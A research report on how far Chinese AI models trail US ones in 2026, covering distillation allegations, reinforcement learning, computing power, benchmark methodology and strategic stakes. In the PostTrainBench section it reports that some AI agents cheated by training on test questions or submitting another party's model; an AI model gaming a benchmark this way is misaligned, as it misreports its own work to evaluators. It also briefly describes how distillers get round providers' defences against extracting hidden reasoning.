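The seven-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 kept 95% of R1's score on MATH, which consists of fairly routine competition problems, but only about 70% of its scores on the harder AIME problems and the GPQA science questions. A distilled model can therefore score almost as well as its teacher on an easy test and much worse on a hard one.

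In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused Moonshot of using hundreds of fraudulent accounts for more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude. According to Anthropic, the requests targeted coding, tool use, data analysis, computer vision and computer control, and Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Anthropic also says details of the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

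The Decoder's *Anthropic accuses Deepseek, Moonshot and MiniMax of stealing Claude's AI data* reports more than 13 million requests from MiniMax and 150,000 from DeepSeek. MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. According to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, Google disrupted a separate campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to make Gemini reveal its reasoning.

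In September Anthropic accused Alibaba of distilling its models through 151 million exchanges, mostly about software engineering and long tasks. That was more than nine times the February total for all three start-ups. Until then, distillation had seemed to involve mainly start-ups. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argued that start-ups needed the data more than large technology groups, which can draw on their other businesses.

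The same month, Anthropic said Moonshot had secretly sent nearly 300,000 Kimi users' requests to Claude and passed off the answers as Kimi's own. The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов* (roughly, "Anthropic found 5,380 fake accounts") reports that Anthropic believes Moonshot then used those answers to train Kimi. China's commerce ministry had earlier said such accusations of industrial-scale distillation had no factual or legal basis.

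The allegation about Kimi K3 came from Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who said in July that Moonshot had used a covert platform to distil Claude Fable and had acquired restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand (Quartz, 2026). Researchers pointed to the lack of evidence for the distillation claim (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

Some evidence does link Moonshot AI's K3 to Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers. This suggests its training data contained Claude's outputs, but they could have come from an older Claude model or from text other people had posted online. According to scaling01, Fable 5 came out only 37 days before K3, so Moonshot could have used it to improve K3 late in training, but could hardly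 have used it to build the underlying model.

Epoch AI estimates that distillation lets a developer reach a given broad level of ability with several times less computing power. The saving can be much larger for narrow skills. Epoch AI notes that about four billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion from Claude. Kyle Chan told a US congressional committee in April 2026 that distillation improves models only to a limited extent and doesn't fully explain Chinese progress.

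The pattern of gaps only partly fits distillation. Chinese models do well at coding and tool use, which Moonshot and MiniMax reportedly targeted, but any developer would want those skills because customers pay for them. DeepSeek made about 1% as many known requests as MiniMax, yet its V4 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.6 on all three of CAISI's mathematics tests. Blocked hacking requests could explain Kimi K3's low cyber scores, but GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits soon afterwards, so lack of access to US outputs can't have made strong cyber skills impossible.

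US companies have since tightened their defences. ChinaTalk reports early evidence from Anthropic that distillers now obtain 90–99% less data. OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. Distillers can get around such defences by, for example, buying access from resellers or training a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. If the defences hold, Chinese models should fall further behind on hard mathematics before they do on coding, where distillers can still see the tool calls.

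### Practice on tasks that a computer can mark

A developer can also improve a model through trial and error. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the model attempts a task several times, a program grades each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the successful ones. The program might compare the model's numerical answer with the correct one or run tests on its code. Developers call the combination of task, tools and grading program an *environment*.

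DeepSeek's version of this method, GRPO, compares attempts at the same task. In its basic form, it gives attempt i the weight

A_i = (r_i − m) / s

where r_i is the attempt's reward (say, 1 for success and 0 for failure), m is the average reward for the group and s is its standard deviation. A positive weight makes the attempt more likely in future and a negative weight makes it less likely. If all the attempts fail, they all have the same reward and the model learns nothing from them.

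This makes a small head start valuable. A model that makes 16 attempts at each task and succeeds 1% of the time will have at least one success to learn from on about 15% of tasks. If it succeeds 10% of the time, that rises to about 81%. Distillation can supply the head start. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), whose author works at the AI company Zyphra, argues that developers mostly use distilled data for this purpose and that the big gains come from the reinforcement learning that follows.

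The gap should therefore be small for tasks that are easy to mark and have plentiful environments, such as bug fixing, terminal work and short-answer mathematics. It should be larger where good work depends on judgement, or where a developer hasn't yet bought or built suitable environments.

GLM-5.3 is the clearest evidence that this kind of training can close a gap. Z.ai kept GLM-5.2's base model and trained it in more environments, on more varied tasks and with more computing power. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) points out that a developer can't simply distil the environments or the systems needed to run them at scale. GLM-5.3 beats Kimi K3 on many benchmarks with only about 750 billion parameters, roughly a quarter as many.

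Kimi K3's results on KernelBench also fit the idea that Chinese models trail less on tasks a computer can mark. Models taking the test write fast code for AI chips, and a computer can check the code's correctness and speed. scaling01 places K3 at the frontier on this test, alongside Fable 5. Chinese models scored far lower than US ones in Surge AI's tests of office work, where marking takes more judgement. But the lag in finance was only a little over four months, so judgement-heavy work doesn't always take Chinese models longer to learn.

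Developers can buy training environments as well as build them. According to Interconnects, many companies buy training data specifically for the benchmarks on which they trail, and US data companies have begun selling to Chinese developers. Such purchases could close a gap suddenly. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* describes how a Chinese developer buys the same material once a US developer's exclusive access ends, then narrows the gap in its next round of training. Waiting can also save money, because sellers often offer older environments to more customers at much lower prices.

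Such purchases could help explain why Chinese models' scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose so rapidly, but nobody has published sales figures showing how much Chinese developers buy or for which tests.

Focusing training on a few skills can also leave a model weak elsewhere. According to Interconnects, GLM-5.3 is probably narrower than Claude Fable or GPT Sol, because Z.ai can concentrate on the most valuable uses while OpenAI and Anthropic have to serve many kinds of customer. Z.ai's main GLM models also don't process images, so the company can put more effort into text and code.

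Kimi K3's lag shows a similar contrast between the two general indexes. scaling01 calculates that K3 trailed by 1.2 to 1.6 months on Artificial Analysis's index, where agentic work and short coding problems made up 58% of the weight. On the Epoch index, which uses a different mix of tests, the lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months.

### Computing power

Estimates of the US advantage in computing power range from about seven to 16 times. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the leading US developers have about 16 times as much as leading Chinese developers, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad, according to ChinaTalk. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the US advantage at nine to one. Dan Wang puts it at about seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. The estimates may differ partly because some compare companies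 and others compare whole countries.

The Institute for Progress calculated that a 16-fold advantage should give the US a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation cuts this lead by about half. The career advice non-profit 80,000 Hours compares the benefit of distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

These figures fit a lead of a little over three months for each doubling of computing power, since a 16-fold advantage is four doublings. At that rate, a nine-fold advantage would give a lead of about ten months, and a seven-fold advantage about nine. Chinese models actually trail by six or seven months, so distillation and everything else would have to account for only two to four months rather than about 6.5. The estimated importance of distillation therefore depends heavily on the ratio of US to Chinese computing power, which nobody knows precisely.

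A general shortage of chips would put Chinese models behind US models on every type of task. It can explain why the gap is wider on some tasks than on others only if it affects some kinds of training more than others.

Larger models usually remember more facts but need more computing power to train, so a shortage of chips should hurt factual knowledge more than skills that a smaller model can learn through practice. This fits DeepSeek's acknowledgement that V3.2 lagged in breadth of knowledge. But Chinese labs can still train large models despite the shortage. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and may be as large as GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, though scaling01 also mentions a rumour that Mythos has ten trillion.

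Epoch AI reports that AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments. A company with fewer chips can try fewer ideas at once, so it should take longer to discover new methods. Copying a method that already works takes fewer experiments. Chinese developers should therefore be furthest behind just after a US breakthrough and then catch up. The sudden US lead on ARC-AGI-3 looks like the early part of this cycle.

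Reinforcement learning takes much more compute on long tasks. Kimi K3 used 120,000 tokens per office task, so 16 practice attempts at one such task would take almost two million tokens, compared with 160,000 for 16 attempts at a mathematics problem with a 10,000-token solution. A chip shortage should therefore make Chinese models lag further on long tasks. The evidence for this is mixed, since they lagged further on UK AISI's simulated attacks but not consistently on other long tasks.

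A shortage of chips may make Chinese models slower or harder to get access to without lowering their benchmark scores. A company can let its model reason for a long time on a few hundred test questions even if it lacks the computing power to do so for millions of customers. Moonshot AI had to stop accepting new users within days of launching K3 because it lacked computing power, but K3's published scores came from its highest effort setting.

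Computing power alone can't easily explain the results in video, where Chinese developers led several rankings in 2026 with far fewer chips than US developers.

### Which causes fit the results

The four causes are hard to tell apart because they would often produce the same gap. Kimi K3's large gap on FrontierMath is consistent with all four, because the problems are mostly private, US models hide the reasoning that solves them, and the problems are hard enough that expensive training and new methods help. The near-tie on SWE-bench Verified doesn't separate the causes either, because its bug-fixing tasks are public, the tool calls are visible and a computer can check the result.

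The cyber results are more useful for telling the possible causes apart. Z.ai greatly improved GLM's hacking ability through further training, even though safeguards on US models block many of the outputs it might have copied. This suggests that Chinese cyber scores had been low because of how the labs trained their models, more than because of limits on distillation.

Chinese developers probably trail on average because they have less computing power, and the gap probably varies by task because distillation and targeted practice help them catch up faster on some skills than on others. The evidence is strongest for targeted practice. Distillation almost certainly helped some models, but how much it contributed is uncertain because developers use it to prepare models for the same reinforcement learning that provides the targeted practice.

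Contamination is the easiest cause to test directly. A tester could write new questions that match a public benchmark in subject and difficulty, then compare how much US and Chinese models' scores drop on the new questions. Leech's AIME comparison came close to this, but its result depended on whose scores he used.

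## Whether headline parity overstates convergence

Several widely quoted reports in 2026 described Chinese AI as level or nearly level with American AI. Most compared the best scores from each country on a single leaderboard. Those comparisons were accurate, but the best Chinese models were still several months behind on broader sets of tests. Some of the longest lag estimates, by contrast, overstate the gap.

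### The parity claims

The best-known claim of parity comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which describes the performance gap between US and Chinese models as "effectively closed" because the top US model led by only 2.7% in March.

Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, publishes its own figure for the gap. According to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), the gap was 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10–15% over the previous year. By October it was 3%, which China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) called the lowest on record. The Chinese state-owned newspaper credited Bloomberg Intelligence and repeated Stanford's figure, so its article isn't a separate measurement.

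Kimi K3 prompted the boldest claims when it came out in July, including Axios' headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued in a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI" that K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom of a six-to-eight-month lag, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. His phrase "a matter of weeks" then spread through news reports such as Shen's *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*.

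Other experts disputed parity even before K3. In April, Chan told Congress that China's top models still lagged by "several months or more".

### A 39-point lead on Arena

Stanford took its figure from Arena's text leaderboard, which ranks models by blind votes. In March, Claude Opus 4.6 had a rating of 1,503 and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview had 1,464. On the Elo scale, a 39-point lead means voters should prefer Opus 4.6's answer about 56% of the time.

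The 2.7% is the 39-point Elo gap divided by a rating of 1,464. It means very little, because the zero point of Elo ratings is arbitrary and only the differences between ratings affect the predicted votes. If Arena subtracted 1,000 from every rating, voters would make the same choices, but the gap would become 8.4%.

Stanford HAI's own figures show that the gap between US and Chinese models had widened over the previous year. In February 2025, DeepSeek-R1 was five points behind OpenAI's o1, which corresponds to losing about 51% of votes. Stanford also reports that the gap between open-weight and closed models "reopened" in 2025, based on a 49-point difference in March 2026, which corresponds to the leader winning 57% of votes. It is hard to see why Stanford describes that gap as reopened but the 39-point gap between US and Chinese models as effectively closed.

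Models can also be close in votes but far apart in ability. Both models can handle many of the requests people make of a chatbot, so voters are often choosing between two acceptable answers. In the same month, Chinese models scored at least 65 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and none had matched GPT-5, then seven months old, on Epoch AI's general index.

Stanford itself warns about Arena, citing a 2025 analysis in which Singh and colleagues argue that developers can test model variants privately and that training on Arena-style data improves a model's results there. The developer Stanford names as having been criticised for using specialised variants is Meta, a US company, so the problem isn't specifically Chinese. Meta disputed the charge that it had trained on test data.

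K3's results on the same leaderboard helped start the July headlines. K3 ranked above the standard version of Claude Opus 4.8 and tied with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Those results are good evidence that people liked K3's answers about as much as Sol's, but they can't show whether K3 could do the mathematics or hacking that most voters never ask for.

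### A 3% gap on LiveBench

Bloomberg Intelligence's October figure comes from LiveBench, a set of questions, puzzles and tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1, and ABC Color's *China redujo "drásticamente" la ventaja de EE.UU. en IA* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 had the leading score of 83.4. The 2.3-point difference is 2.8% of the leader's score.

A percentage gap makes more sense on LiveBench than on Arena, because LiveBench scores run from 0 to 100 and zero means that a model got nothing right. But a percentage still makes the gap look small when both scores are high. DeepSeek's model fell 18.9 points short of 100 and Anthropic's fell 16.6 short, so DeepSeek's shortfall was 14% larger.

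The same two models were further apart on ExpertCrowd-SWE, Toptal's mostly unpublished coding test. Fable 5.1's odds of success were about 1.8 times DeepSeek's there, compared with about 1.2 times on LiveBench.

Robert Lea, the Bloomberg Intelligence analyst behind the figure, was more careful than some headline writers. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* reports his caution that such rankings shift, and that only three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese. In China Daily, Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University said China was two to three months behind, and Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, pointed to weaknesses in demanding reasoning and tool use.

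### Kimi K3: six weeks or five months behind

The analyst scaling01 calculated K3's lag in several ways soon after its release.

| Comparison | Months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, nearest US models | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis index, trend lines | 2.9 |
| Epoch index (preliminary), nearest US models | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Epoch index (preliminary), trend lines | 6.1 |
| Forecast for matching Claude Mythos Preview, counted from its release | 8.6 to 11 |

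The first row supports Fedasiuk's "matter of weeks" estimate. K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, between Opus 4.8 at 56 and Fable 5 at 60. Those models came out 49 and 37 days before K3, which gives lags of 1.6 and 1.2 months. The lower figure understates the lag because it treats K3 as equal to Fable 5, which scored three points higher.

K3's preliminary score on Epoch's index was 155.5, with a 90% range of 153.9 to 158.2. That placed it between GPT-5.3 Codex, released in early February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released in early March. Epoch's fuller data in September showed a similar lag of 5.3 months.

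Most of the difference between six weeks and five months seems to come from the choice of tests. The Artificial Analysis index was weighted towards agentic work and short coding problems, which suited K3, while the preliminary Epoch score also drew on FrontierMath, where K3 did badly, and on factual recall and chess puzzles. Before Epoch's results arrived, scaling01 predicted K3's Epoch score from its Artificial Analysis score, using the usual relationship between the two indexes. The prediction of 158.3 was 2.8 points too high, which equals roughly 2.4 months at the US pace of about 14 points a year. That would explain well over half of the discrepancy, although the actual score was within the prediction's margin of error.

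The trend-line lags are longer because they include earlier Chinese models, which trailed by more. K3 did better than the trend, and scaling01 left open whether it was an outlier or the start of faster progress.

The last row forecasts when Chinese models will match Mythos Preview. scaling01 estimated that Mythos Preview would score 161 on Epoch's index, then extended the Chinese trends until they reached that score. Moonshot's own trend reaches it in late December 2026 and the overall Chinese trend in March 2027, which are 8.6 and 11 months after Mythos Preview's release in April. A better estimate of how long Chinese developers still needed is 5.3 to 7.7 months, counted from K3's release in July. The forecast of 11 months is not directly comparable with the six weeks, which was measured against a different US model.

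If the July trends continued, Chinese models would overtake US ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027 but never on Epoch's.

Moonshot's own results were more favorable to K3 than either index was. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But Moonshot chose which tests to report, and 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work, while none covered cyber operations or working with very long texts.

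### How new tests changed the gap

Artificial Analysis revised its index several times in 2026, and the gap between US and Chinese models grew much wider. In August, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both scored 60, three points below Claude Opus 5, according to Techmeme's *Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with max reasoning scores 60*. By late November, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, and Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which reports the November scores, attributes the wider gap to both the index's new method and better US models.

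Comparing models that Artificial Analysis scored under more than one version partly separates the two causes. A company post archived by The Code gives scores on version 4.3, which Artificial Analysis introduced after its August figures. The last column treats each score as a percentage of tasks completed, which is only roughly true.

| Version | US model | Chinese model | Gap in points | Odds ratio |
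|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 (August) | Claude Opus 5, 63 | Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, 60 | 3 | 1.1 |
| 4.3 | Claude Opus 5, 51 | Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, 44 | 7 | 1.3 |
| 4.3 | Claude Fable 5.1, 53 | Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, 44 | 9 | 1.4 |
| 5 (late November) | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47 | 18 | 2.1 |

The first two rows compare the same models, so the four-point increase must come from the new method. Replacing Opus 5 with the newer Fable 5.1 adds another two points. The remaining nine points come from the move to version 5 and new models from both countries. Separating these two effects reliably would require a pair of models scored on both versions.

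The contents of version 5 suggest that the method accounts for a good part of those nine points. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Terminal-Bench-Science now makes up 15% of the index. In Moonshot's own results, K3.1 Pro trailed GPT-6 Astra on that test by 30 points, a gap that would put it 4.5 points behind on the index. FrontierCode 2.0 makes up another 15%, and Kimi K2.6 trailed Opus 4.8 badly on an earlier version of that test. The index total no longer includes GDPval-AA, a test of office work on which K3 beat Opus 4.8 in July.

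An earlier revision had a similar effect. On 7 June, Opus 4.8 was 6.7 points ahead of the Chinese model MiniMax M3 and 9.9 ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026). Nine days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1 of the index, and both gaps widened to 12 points.

In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond because it was saturated, and gave more weight to private tests to prevent gaming. None of this shows that it meant to make Chinese models look worse. A test on which every model scores over 90% shrinks the average gap, so removing it widens the gap even if no model has changed. The newer versions of the index probably distinguish better between the best models. But the gap still depends on the weights Artificial Analysis chooses, and would be smaller if Terminal-Bench-Science had a weight of 5% instead of 15%.

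For the same reason, the 18-point gap isn't evidence that Chinese developers fell behind by 15 points in three months. Raschka (2026) dates and labels every index score in a public gallery of model designs, because a change in score can reflect the tests as well as the models. The gap also can't be converted directly into months, because that would require finding the first US model to score 47 on version 5, and Artificial Analysis has not rescored every older model.

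### Unreleased US models

Leaderboards rank the models that testers can use, and US companies have often had better models internally. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before selected customers did, according to scaling01.

Counting such models doesn't necessarily change the lag. K3's lag depends on when a US model first reached K3's level, and Mythos Preview was well above that level. Including Mythos Preview increases the US lead in capability and moves the forecast date for China to catch up further into the future, but K3 is still about five months behind on Epoch's index.

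Measuring the lag by when models became available inside companies would change it only by the difference between US and Chinese release delays, since Chinese developers also have models ready before they release them. scaling01 argues that US companies do more thorough safety testing, which might add about a month to the true lag. That is a reasonable guess.

In July scaling01 also suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back stronger models because of legal uncertainty. GPT-6 Astra came out seven weeks after K3 and solved nearly all the hard FrontierMath problems that K3 had failed. OpenAI very likely already had much of that ability when commentators were declaring the US lead over. It is much less clear whether the company delayed the release for legal reasons.

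Withdrawn models create a similar problem. When Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.1 in mid-June, Anthropic's Fable 5 led with 60 points but was temporarily unavailable, so the best available model was Anthropic's Opus 4.8, at 56. The two best open-weight models, both Chinese, scored 44. The US lead over them was 16 points with Fable 5 included and 12 without it.

### Reasons to think the lag is shorter

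The most prominent estimates of a long lag come from CAISI. It is part of the US Commerce Department, which also restricts exports of AI chips to China, so critics have reason to question its neutrality. CAISI responds that it finalised its tests before evaluating DeepSeek V4 Pro. But the tests could still have happened to favour US models, because CAISI built one of the nine tests itself and decided how much each domain counted.

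Epoch AI's estimate is a better defence of CAISI's figure. Epoch isn't a government body and uses different tests, yet its data put V4 Pro 8.5 months behind, close to CAISI's estimate of eight. Political bias is therefore unlikely to explain much of CAISI's figure.

CAISI's use of the same simple scaffold for every model is a more serious concern, since GLM-5.2 gained much more than its US rivals when Vals AI used a different scaffold and allowed more text. A common scaffold is fair because it tests every model under the same conditions, but it can understate how well a model would work for a customer using its maker's own software.

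CAISI's lag estimates also cover downloadable models from DeepSeek and Z.ai, which weren't always China's best. In early June, Alibaba's closed Qwen3.7-Max scored 56.6 on the Artificial Analysis index, while DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 51.5. Qwen3.7-Max came out less than four weeks after V4 Pro and was six months behind US models, according to Epoch's data. Using CAISI's eight-month estimate as the national lag in June therefore overstated it by about two months. ByteDance is an even clearer omission, since its closed model was the best Chinese one on Arena in March, 40 points above DeepSeek's.

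Some features of the Artificial Analysis index could also put Chinese models at a disadvantage. Its tests are mostly in English, and Yu told China Daily that Chinese models can have an advantage in Chinese-language tasks. In AA-Briefcase, the office test that makes up 15% of the index, AI models judge much of the work. Artificial Analysis uses one judge each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to reduce bias towards any one family of models. But all three judges are US models, so if US models share a style that the judges score more highly, the panel won't correct for it.

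Lag estimates also usually leave out cost. They compare models at their highest settings, where the best US models can be very expensive. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs Kimi K3* shows how much cost matters on version 4.3.2 of the index.

| Model and setting | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, maximum effort | 51 | $5.86 |
| Claude Opus 5, medium effort | 45 | $2.19 |
| Kimi K3, maximum effort | 44 | $2.00 |
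| Claude Opus 5, low effort | 39 | $1.10 |

K3 was seven points behind Opus 5 when both ran at maximum effort, but only one point behind when they cost about the same. On a budget of $2 per task, the two were nearly level. K3 was hardly cheaper than Opus 5 at the same level of ability, which is evidence against the common assumption that Chinese models are much cheaper.

By the autumn, Chinese models had no general cost advantage. On version 4.3, GPT-6 Astra had the lowest cost per task at each of its five ability settings. But GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller Chinese model, scored 42, and no cheaper model scored as high.

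## Which gaps matter most strategically

A short lag in one domain can matter more to national power than a long lag in another. For example, a country four months behind at finding software flaws may lose secrets, which is more serious than the business it would lose by being seven months behind at generating still images.

A gap matters strategically if it is in a capability that speeds up AI progress, helps a country's military or intelligence services, or brings wealth and influence through wide use. The ratings below are rough judgements.

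| Domain | Further AI progress | Military and intelligence | Wealth and influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research tasks | High | Low at first | Low at first |
| Software engineering | High | Medium | High |
| Mathematics and science | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Long tasks and office work | Medium | Medium | High |
| Cyber operations | Low | High | Medium |
| Images and video | Low | Low to medium | Medium |

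Software engineering matters a lot for AI progress because AI research consists largely of writing and running code, and for wealth because companies pay for coding help. Cyber skill matters most for security but does little to produce a better model. Mathematics has some security value through codebreaking. Video generation supports a large entertainment business in China, but it is hard to see how a lead there would help a country in the other domains.

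### How a small lead could grow

AI models already help build their successors. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Dario Amodei, 2026) argues that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly for this reason. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he can see this work directly but also has a commercial interest in how governments respond.

Faster progress widens the gap in ability at any given time, but it lengthens the time lag only if the follower takes longer than the leader to make the same gains.

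More computing power could allow this, because a company with more chips can run more experiments and more AI researchers at once. Parrack estimates that a leading US lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The speed-up is smaller than the chip advantage because some of the work can't be done in parallel.

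Suppose the follower starts L months behind, the leader takes T months to reach the next milestone, and the leader works s times as fast. The follower's lag at that milestone is then:

new lag = L + (s − 1) × T

If the follower starts six months behind, and takes 1.9 times as long as the leader to reach a milestone that takes the leader six months, the lag grows to 11.4 months. If the follower can copy enough to work at the leader's speed, the lag stays at six months.

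Copying and other advantages of following seem to have roughly cancelled the US advantage in chips so far, as the average lag since 2023 has been about seven months. Parrack warns that China could erase much of a US lead overnight by stealing a model's weights or training methods. US labs can also lose time through their own mistakes. According to Parrack, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months in 2026.

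### Tests of AI research

PostTrainBench is the most direct comparison of Chinese and US models on AI research. It covers post-training, the stage that turns a model that only continues text into a useful assistant. Post-training takes up a large and growing part of AI developers' work. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, cites SemiAnalysis estimates that put it at about 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 and a projected 55% by late 2026.

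*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave each AI agent a small model, a target test, internet access and ten hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. The agent had to find data, write the training code and submit the best model it could produce. Each agent repeated this for every combination of four small models and seven tests, which cover mathematics, science, coding, tool calls, writing and health advice. The small models averaged 7.5% before the agents trained them, while the versions trained by their developers averaged 51.1%.

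In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 led with 23.2%, and the best Chinese model, GLM-5, scored 13.9%. The scaffold explains part of that gap. GLM-5 ran in OpenCode, a general-purpose scaffold. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's own scaffold but only 7.7% in OpenCode. In OpenCode, GLM-5 was one percentage point behind Gemini 3 Pro, which was released less than three months earlier.

By summer the gap was much smaller. These scores come from *TrainExplorer* (2026), a paper from Alibaba and several Beijing institutions.

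| Model | Country | Scaffold | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | US | Codex | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | US | Claude Code | 32.9% |
| Kimi K3 | China | Claude Code | 32.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | China | Claude Code | 31.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | US | Claude Code | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | US | Codex | 27.2% |

Kimi K3 was less than a point behind Opus 4.8, which came out seven weeks earlier, so its lag on this test was under two months. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports scores of 34.3% for GLM-5.2, 34.1% for Opus 4.8 and 30.7% for Claude Fable 5. In March, scores for the same agent typically varied by about two points from run to run, so these three results are close to a tie.

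K3's whole deficit against GPT-5.6 Sol comes from one of the seven tests. On BFCL, which checks whether a model can write a correct request to a software tool, the models K3 trained averaged 9.7% and those Sol trained averaged 94.4%. Given the benchmark's weights, this difference put K3 6.3 points behind, more than its overall deficit of 4.3 points. K3 beat Sol on four of the other six tests. BFCL results varied widely between runs in March, when GPT-5.2 averaged 52.5% with a standard deviation of 41 points.

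The Alibaba team then built a scaffold that draws on a library of more than 300 research papers and changes one part of the training process at a time. The scaffold raised GLM-5.2's score from 31.7% to 39.0%, above Sol's. This shows that Chinese researchers can automate some of this work without a US model. It isn't a fair comparison of the two models, though, because Sol might improve just as much in the same scaffold.

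PostTrainBench covers only a small part of AI research. The agents mostly apply known methods to models with at most four billion parameters, and they optimize for a single test in each run. Some agents also cheated by training on the test questions or submitting a model someone else had trained. An AI judge checks for cheating, and any run it flags gets the untrained model's score.

KernelBench tests a narrower skill, writing kernels, which are small programs that tell a graphics chip (GPU) how to carry out an operation such as multiplying two tables of numbers. It has 250 problems at three levels of difficulty. As scaling01 explains, faster kernels cut the cost of serving customers and let researchers test new ideas sooner. K3's frontier-level result is therefore especially useful to a Chinese company, which needs to get as much as possible out of each chip.

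KernelBench scores may be unreliable. According to *KernelBench-Verified* (2026), several research teams have found weaknesses in how the benchmark checks whether a kernel is correct, and many published results will probably change substantially under stricter checks.

The gap is much wider on broader scientific work. In late October, Artificial Analysis confirmed that Kimi K3.1 Pro was far behind GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science, scoring 34% to Astra's 63%, according to ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026; roughly, "Intelligence Index v5 goes live").

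How close China is on AI research therefore depends on which kind of work drives progress. By the summer, Chinese models were nearly level at running known methods quickly and cheaply, but well behind on the kind of scientific work in Terminal-Bench-Science. PostTrainBench and KernelBench both give the agent a score to raise, and Chinese models tend to do well on that kind of task.

### Military and intelligence advantage

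A lead of a few months can matter in cyber operations because a software flaw is most useful before anyone else knows about it. A country with a better model could search widely used software, find flaws its rivals had missed and use them to spy. It can keep the access it gains, or the files it copies, long after its rivals' models catch up.

The leader can also use those months for defence. If its companies fix the flaws first, a rival that gets an equally good model four months later will find fewer of them. How much this helps depends on who gets the model and how quickly they install the fixes. Early access to Claude Mythos Preview gave selected organisations time to prepare but did little for everyone else. Hospitals and small companies often run old software for years, so attackers can still do damage there with a model well behind the frontier.

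Once a Chinese company publishes the weights of a model with strong hacking skills, criminals and other governments can use it too. A four-month lag in cyber capabilities is therefore roughly the time everyone has to prepare, as well as the time until China catches up. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* discusses whether Beijing has any way to catch such a model before its developer publishes the weights. Its scenarios range from letting releases continue, through restricted access like Anthropic's, to full nationalisation.

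The military value of a lead in AI models is much harder to judge outside cyber operations. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a marginal advantage in a frontier model would become military domination, and why it should outweigh manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances. A Harvard Kennedy School article similarly argues that using robots and industrial AI at scale takes local government support, investors and manufacturers willing to put them on the factory floor, none of which comes from a lead in language models. On this view, China could trail on every test in this report and still lead in using AI in factories.

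In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei argued that sufficiently powerful AI would be a different kind of asset, like suddenly gaining a country of ten million people, all at the level of Nobel Prize winners in any field. If AI reaches that level, a lead in general ability would matter more than a lead in any single domain. But the comparison depends on the number of copies of the AI as much as on their talent, and the number of copies depends on chips.

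### Price and adoption

Chinese models have won many users by being cheap enough and good enough, but their makers have earned little from it. Bloomberg Businessweek and Vals AI asked seven models to build an online shop for a fictional coffee company, in a test that El Financiero describes. Most of the sites worked perfectly apart from occasional design errors. The costs were very different:

| Model | Country | Cost of the website |
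|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | US | $48.99 |
| Kimi K3 | China | $11.91 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | US | $4.35 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | China | $4.08 |

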